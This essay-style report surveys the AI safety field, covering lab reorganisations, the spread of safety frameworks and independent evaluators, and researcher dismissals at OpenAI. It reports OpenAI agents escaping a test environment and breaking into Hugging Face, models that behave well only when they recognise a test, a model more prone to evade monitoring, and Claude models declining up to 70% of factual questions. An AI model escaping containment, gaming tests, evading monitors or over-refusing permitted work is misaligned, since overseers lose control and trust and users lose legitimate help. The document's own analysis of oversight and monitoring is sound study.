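The community's own counts leave out much research that other engineers would call AI safety. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large publication databases in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened nearly 2,800 papers and kept 383, most of them peer-reviewed.

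The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and others with monitoring, attacks on models and how a system can explore safely while it learns. One large cluster applied ideas from control engineering to keep learning systems within set limits, often in simulations. These researchers prove results about stability and constraints, so more people have worked on formal guarantees, and for longer, than a list of AI safety organisations would suggest. But most of their guarantees are for systems with clear goals and limits, which are hard to define for a general-purpose assistant.

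Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that treating AI safety as a project about human extinction may drive away people who could contribute to it. Their results support a narrower claim, that many researchers work on safety problems without starting from extinction. The results do not show how many of those researchers were discouraged from joining the community that does.

Undesirable behaviour had the fewest papers of the eight kinds of risk in the sample. This category included the questions closest to agent foundations, such as whether a system will accept correction and what happens if it can rewrite its own code. The wider literature therefore does not seem to make up for the labs' lack of interest in those questions. But part of the result comes from the method, because the search excluded forum posts and most work without peer review, where such research usually appears. The search terms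 also included "robust", which would have brought in many papers on noisy data.

### OpenAI reorganises its safety teams

Who manages safety researchers can also affect what they study. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him. This reorganisation was the second in less than two years to place OpenAI's safety organisation under a research leader.

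The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded to the report, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, nobody disputes that senior staff in OpenAI's existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Jain. People disagree about whether this still amounts to a preparedness team. The Next Web first published Constantin's story without asking OpenAI for comment and later said it should have asked.

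The range of research depends more on who can approve an unusual project than on what the team is called. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can see problems early and get a fix into the next version. But if the same manager is responsible for both research and safety, researchers have fewer people to appeal to when a project would delay a release or need many processors. Dividing the work by subject may bring in more expertise on biology or hacking but make it easier to miss a risk that involves both.

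Neither report shows that OpenAI dropped an agenda. The company could show whether the change mattered by publishing the computing power and staff its safety projects had in the six months before July 2026 and the six months after.

### Is alignment research a monoculture?

The criticism that the labs' research is a monoculture applies most strongly to iterative alignment. Supporters of iterative alignment have to assume, among other things, that a model will not deceive people successfully the first time it tries, and that training for good behaviour also removes bad behaviour nobody tested for. If either assumption is wrong, it may fail in every lab's models at once. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large companies it examined, so the labs have few people working on other approaches.

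However, the labs disagree with one another. Anthropic has separate teams for interpretability, its models' character and the possibility that models have welfare. Google DeepMind has published a long account of its approach and studies debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges between them. OpenAI has studied how to monitor a model's written reasoning, but Arb found no public alignment agenda there. The company leaders' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from about zero to 25%.

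Some differences between the labs' methods would protect the field if one method failed. For example, an interpretability tool might detect a deceptive model that human raters had approved. Other differences offer less protection, because the labs' methods mostly examine or adjust large language models. If a future system worked very differently, many of today's tools might fail at the same time.

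At least one lab has also moved away from a popular interpretability method. Many groups adopted sparse autoencoders, which are small networks designed to separate a large model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, such as deception or unsafe code. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported poor results when it tried to use them for practical tasks, and gave the research a lower priority. Anthropic continued with related methods that trace how such concepts combine to produce an answer.

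Groups that were just following one another would have been less likely to divide in this way, and a team affected by groupthink less likely to publish evidence against its own work. The neglected agendas have rarely had tests this clear. Researchers can measure whether a sparse autoencoder helps detect harmful requests, but it is harder to say what a theory of agency should have achieved after five years.

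The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, became closely associated with agent foundations. The field growth analysis lists the technical programme of the institute, which now works on advocacy, as closing in 2024. The closure is some evidence against agent foundations, since its most committed supporters had years to produce work that others would adopt. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because an institute may also close a programme when it expects powerful AI to arrive before the research can finish.

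Formal guarantees have also met doubts within the field. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the researcher Adam Gleave was unconvinced that the ambitious versions could work and thought the more manageable ones avoided the hard parts of the problem. Another reader objected that he gave no reasons. An expert's general impression has some value, but an example of a specification that nobody had managed to write would be more useful to a researcher considering the agenda.

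### Telling deserved neglect from accidental neglect

A research agenda deserves neglect if people who examined it carefully found that more work was unlikely to help. The neglect is accidental if the agenda has few researchers because it makes no money, lacks mentors or never appealed to a large funder. Staff numbers alone don't distinguish the two kinds of neglect.

A research area can have low output because few people work on it. Arb lists 12 outputs for the roughly ten people working on multi-agent theory and 33 for the 100 to 200 people reverse engineering networks, so multi-agent theory has several times as many outputs per person. But the lists are incomplete, a short forum post can count as much as a year of experiments, and the counts don't measure whether the work made any system safer.

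An agenda can disappear from a lab without anyone showing that it failed. For example, Arb's list of inactive agendas includes Meta FAIR's work on world models, which LeCun now continues at AMI Labs.

Better evidence would come from people's reasons for rejecting or abandoning the work. Funders could publish their reasons for refusing proposals, with the applicants' permission, so that others could see whether reviewers found a technical obstacle or just preferred something more familiar. Researchers who left a neglected agenda could say whether they had lost confidence in it or could no longer get paid to work on it. If people with different employers and funders independently ran into the same obstacle, that would suggest the agenda was neglected for good reason.

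Even an unpromising agenda may be worth a small team if it could succeed where the main approach fails. Suppose that iterative alignment has a 70% chance of being workable and that, if it is, 500 people would have a 95% chance of making it work. The field would still fail about a third of the time. Ten more people might raise the 95% to 95.1%, which would add 0.07 percentage points to the overall chance of success. If the same ten people had a 2% chance of succeeding with an independent approach, they would add about 0.67 points, nearly ten times as much.

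In this example, leaving the alternative alone is right only if ten people have less than about a 0.2% chance of making it work. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 2% chance in research this speculative, so believing that the idea is unlikely to work isn't enough to dismiss it confidently. The calculation also depends on the alternative being independent, and a formal guarantee that relies on a language model to write its specification could fail for the same reason as the model.

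A funder could learn more by giving a neglected agenda five years of support and agreeing with its researchers beforehand on what they should achieve in the first two. For formal guarantees, the goal might be a useful program with a safety specification that outside experts have tried and failed to exploit. For multi-agent safety, it might be to predict a harmful interaction between commercial agents before anyone observes it. Agent foundations would be the hardest to judge, but its researchers could name a design that their theory rules out and let engineers at a lab try to prove them wrong.

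## The spread of safety practices among labs

Shared training and friendships among researchers may narrow what the labs study, but they can also help good safety practices spread between labs. Since 2023, the leading companies have copied one another's safety policies, tested one another's models and let some of the same outsiders check their work, often before any law required it. If these ties made this possible, they are a benefit of having so many researchers in a few companies, though they could also make lax practices seem normal.

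### Why rivals need to trust each other

Suppose two labs are each considering a safety test that delays every new model by a month. The test is worth 3 units to a lab in avoided accidents, but a lab that runs it alone loses customers worth 5 units. If both run it, neither loses customers. A lab that thinks its rival will run the test with probability *p* expects to gain 3 − 5(1 − *p*) from running it, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.4.

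Two labs could both benefit from a safety test that neither runs, because neither trusts the other to run it. People who trained with the rival's staff, or used to work there, can judge its intentions better than strangers can. These personal ties are the best argument for a close-knit field, because they can help safety practices spread without requiring a lab to act against its own interests, and before regulators know enough to write a rule.

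Employees made a similar argument in early 2026, when the US government was pressing AI companies to drop limits on military uses. Anthropic had rejected the government's terms, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating over them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signatories, who wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies with a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter showed staff at each company where some of their counterparts stood, but it could not bind their employers.

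### Law, imitation and professional norms

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways that organisations in the same field grow alike, a process they called institutional isomorphism. In coercive isomorphism, a government or another organisation with power over a company demands a practice. In mimetic isomorphism, managers who are unsure what works copy an organisation that seems successful. In normative isomorphism, people with the same training and professional networks bring the same idea of proper conduct to each employer. They stressed that organisations can grow alike in these ways without getting better at their work.

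Each route should leave different evidence. If law or government pressure explains a practice, labs should adopt it around official deadlines, even if they share no staff. If labs are imitating a competitor, they should adopt it after the competitor announces it. If professional norms explain it, labs should adopt it after someone who believes in it joins them.

### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a published plan in which a company describes how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and which safeguards it will add if it finds them.

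| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework, and days later 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish their own |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft |
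| January 2026 | A California law requiring large developers to publish frameworks takes effect |
| January 2027 | Similar laws in New York and Illinois are due to take effect |

Professional ties help explain where the idea came from. Anthropic developed its policy with advice from the evaluation group now called METR, which was then part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Both Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI.

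Professional ties do not fully explain why OpenAI followed Anthropic's example. Before a summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced in October that it was working on one. Anthropic's example and the government's request came within a few weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate from those of professional ties. OpenAI's drafts and emails from that autumn might show which mattered most.

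The later adopters provide clearer evidence. The frameworks promised in Seoul were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs within about a week of it. Friendships among safety researchers are unlikely to explain that timing. A small circle seems to have designed the practice, which then spread to other companies through a public promise to governments. The California law now prevents large developers from abandoning their frameworks but lets them decide much of what goes in them.

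### Testing a rival's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had designed and run on the other's models. Each lab relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer and got more wrong.

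The exchange was useful because the labs had made different choices, so each could see faults that the other's staff might have accepted as normal. No law required the exchange, and ordinary competition explains it poorly because the results gave each company's competitors something to quote. Staff ties explain it better, since several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. But these two companies also talked most about safety and had reputations to protect, which could also explain why they took part. If staff ties were decisive, Google DeepMind would have been a natural third partner because it shares former staff with both, but it took no part.

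*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from July 2025, is stronger evidence of ties between labs. Its 41 authors included senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with researchers from universities, non-profits and the British government. They argued that developers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that new training methods or designs could make this impossible. They asked developers to measure how readable the reasoning is and consider the result when deciding how to train or release a model.

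In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall that they started the paper before any of them joined OpenAI as safety staff. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. At OpenAI, Korbak worked on keeping models' reasoning readable, and Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep it that way. In this case the practice spread through researchers changing employers, as DiMaggio and Powell's normative route predicts.

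OpenAI's models became harder to monitor despite agreement on the principle. In a letter of September 9, 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had released its Astra model after acknowledging that it would be harder to monitor and more prone to evade monitoring. The senator also asked about "recurrent depth", a design in which a network repeats its internal calculations before producing any text, so less of its reasoning may appear in words. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the joint paper, has publicly called readable reasoning fragile and said that it is getting worse. A lab can depart from a norm that its most senior scientist supports when a less readable model performs better.

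### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluation was limited at first. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* complained that companies at the AI Seoul Summit had agreed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Another commenter, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, wanted to test models before release but needed each lab's agreement. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unpublished documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

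The labs committed to much more outside scrutiny after July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 28, METR proposed how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and OpenAI then brought METR in to study this one. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators far deeper access to the company. Sam Altman responded by making the same promise for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

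Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* that evaluators say they need access to more than a finished model, because newer models are better at recognising tests and may behave well only while someone is watching. By comparing versions from different points in training, evaluators might find out when a bad habit appeared and which rewards encouraged it. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a model had ever tried to undermine its own safety training. Several evaluators also wanted the terms written down, ideally in law, so that they would not become contractors working on the companies' terms. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton set out its own conditions.

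In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff take part. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They work in a secure room and are limited to agreed subjects. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

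The shock of the Hugging Face break-in best explains why both companies acted that autumn, and competition for a good reputation explains why Altman matched Amodei's promise. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. They may also have been anticipating legal requirements. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

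OpenAI seems to have copied the promise more fully than the practice. Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's scheme fell far short of what Altman had offered (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt a respected practice for appearances and keep it separate from their real work. It is too early to accuse OpenAI of that, because the company describes these agreements as a first phase. A better test would be whether an assessor's finding ever delays a release.

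Because METR is present at both companies, its staff can recognise at one lab a problem they have seen at the other, but they may also miss the same kinds of problems at both. OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which matter because people often move between evaluators and labs. Balesni, for example, moved from Apollo to OpenAI, which later invited Apollo in. Accenture's people come from a different profession, so they may know less about AI models but be more likely to make different mistakes.

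### Who stands behind "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the first signatories. By early August the appeal had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

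The appeal had support from the companies as well as their staff. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within about a day. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" while at OpenAI and count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories, about three in ten, but do not name an organiser.

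More than a thousand signatures therefore represent far fewer independent judgements. Many signatories had the same colleagues, and their chief executives had made signing safe. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have wanted privacy for reasons unrelated to their employer, but others probably still worried about speaking in public despite official approval.

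*Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) attributes the appeal to shared culture. Sam argues that many of the labs' early technical staff already believed AI would surpass people and escape control, so they read ordinary security failures as confirmation. Sam also warns that a coordinated slowdown would normally count as improper collusion between competitors. The appeal's signatories gave a different explanation, similar to the example of the two labs: none of them can risk slowing down alone.

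Shared culture cannot be the full explanation, because it would probably have led the labs to agree on open-weight models too, and they disagreed about those the same month. Anthropic did not sign a public letter defending such models, which anyone can download, and issued its own position stressing the danger that criminals and authoritarian governments would misuse AI. Researchers could use the 867 public names to test the role of culture further, by checking whether people with a background in the AI safety community signed more often than colleagues who did the same job, and whether the difference was smaller among those who had worked on the July incident.

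The two companies acted together again in December 2026, when they issued a joint statement on weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data. They had informed the government, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards against misuse. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research, but their statement announced no pause. A request from the same agency would explain why they spoke at the same time. Their caution could also come from the long-standing practice in computer security of telling the people affected by a flaw before publishing it. Records of when the companies first consulted each other would help show which explanation is right.

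### How a weaker norm becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a group's standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber seals in its booster rockets were meant to keep hot gas away from the joints. On earlier flights, engineers found that gas had reached and damaged the seals. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and allowed flights to continue. The next safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. People were following their organisation's rules, but those rules came to permit damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

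A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had a 3% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 48% of the time.

Vaughan's explanation differs from groupthink. Some engineers did object the night before the launch because the weather was unusually cold. By then, years of accepting damage had made their evidence look too weak to stop a flight.

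Labs have also made their safety frameworks easier to relax. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned in a revision of its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

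In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Kaplan argued that a pause by one company would achieve little while competitors continued. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay only under narrower conditions, including that it is ahead of its competitors. It also promised regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

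These clauses are reasonable for one lab, since a lab in the two-lab example also has no reason to be careful alone, but they become dangerous when every lab has one. Suppose five labs have safeguards of strength 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. If each relaxes to the level of its weakest rival, all five end at 5. A legal minimum of 7 would keep every lab at 7 or above. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the weakest rival would slow the decline, but only if OpenAI can measure the strength of its rivals' safeguards.

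Labs may have copied this escape clause from one another, as they copied the frameworks, but competition would push them towards it even if their staff had never met. Kaplan's argument is explicitly about competitors. Staff ties might still make the clause easier to accept, because readers who know that careful people at three labs approved similar wording have less reason to question it.

### Dissent at OpenAI

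Close ties spread good practice only if people can say when something is wrong. In 2024, current and former employees of several labs asked AI companies to allow open criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not punish people who report risks or use contracts to silence them, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies*. California's law has since added some protection for whistleblowers.

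Companies can also weaken dissent without punishing anyone. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which managers break up a critical team and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Constantin counts the preparedness team as the third safety group that OpenAI has dissolved, after superalignment and AGI readiness, though OpenAI denies disbanding it. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that a spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams when an earlier leader left.

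In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company gave no details of the violations and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

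The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and wrote that the company objected to how he communicated with METR. He and his colleagues say OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation. Balesni was discussing commitments on readable reasoning with other companies. He says senior managers supported the discussions and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about less monitorable designs to the press.

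Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have a clear rule about confidential information while its managers routinely encourage people to bend it. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could compare the three's actions with those of colleagues in the same months and publish a summary. If others had shared similar material without trouble, it would be hard to defend the claim that the policy was clear.

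The dismissals would affect how safety practices spread, whatever the committee found. Much of the cooperation between labs has relied on informal contact among people who trust one another, and colleagues who cannot tell which contact is allowed will probably avoid it. The researchers asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups, which would protect both secrets and cooperation.

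David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's transparency work on safety, resigned in the same week and explained why in The Atlantic. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models, finding problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as models become more capable. TechCrunch reported no link between his departure and the dismissals.

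Robinson's criticism is close to Vaughan's. A lab that expects to learn from failures has little reason to stop after any one of them. In the most worrying example, monitors raised an alarm during a training run, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay. To show that OpenAI had normalised such failures, Robinson would need evidence that it kept lowering its standards after seeing them.

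Some evidence, however, suggests that OpenAI still notices its own warning signs. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cancelled a flagship release, GPT-6.1 Astra, that week because the model had failed its internal safety tests. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

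Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power, where layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. According to the Chinese account, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety. Hiring such people would bring in habits from outside the AI labs, but they would need the authority to stop a training run. The engineers who objected to Challenger's launch knew its boosters well, but their managers at the contractor that built the boosters overruled them.
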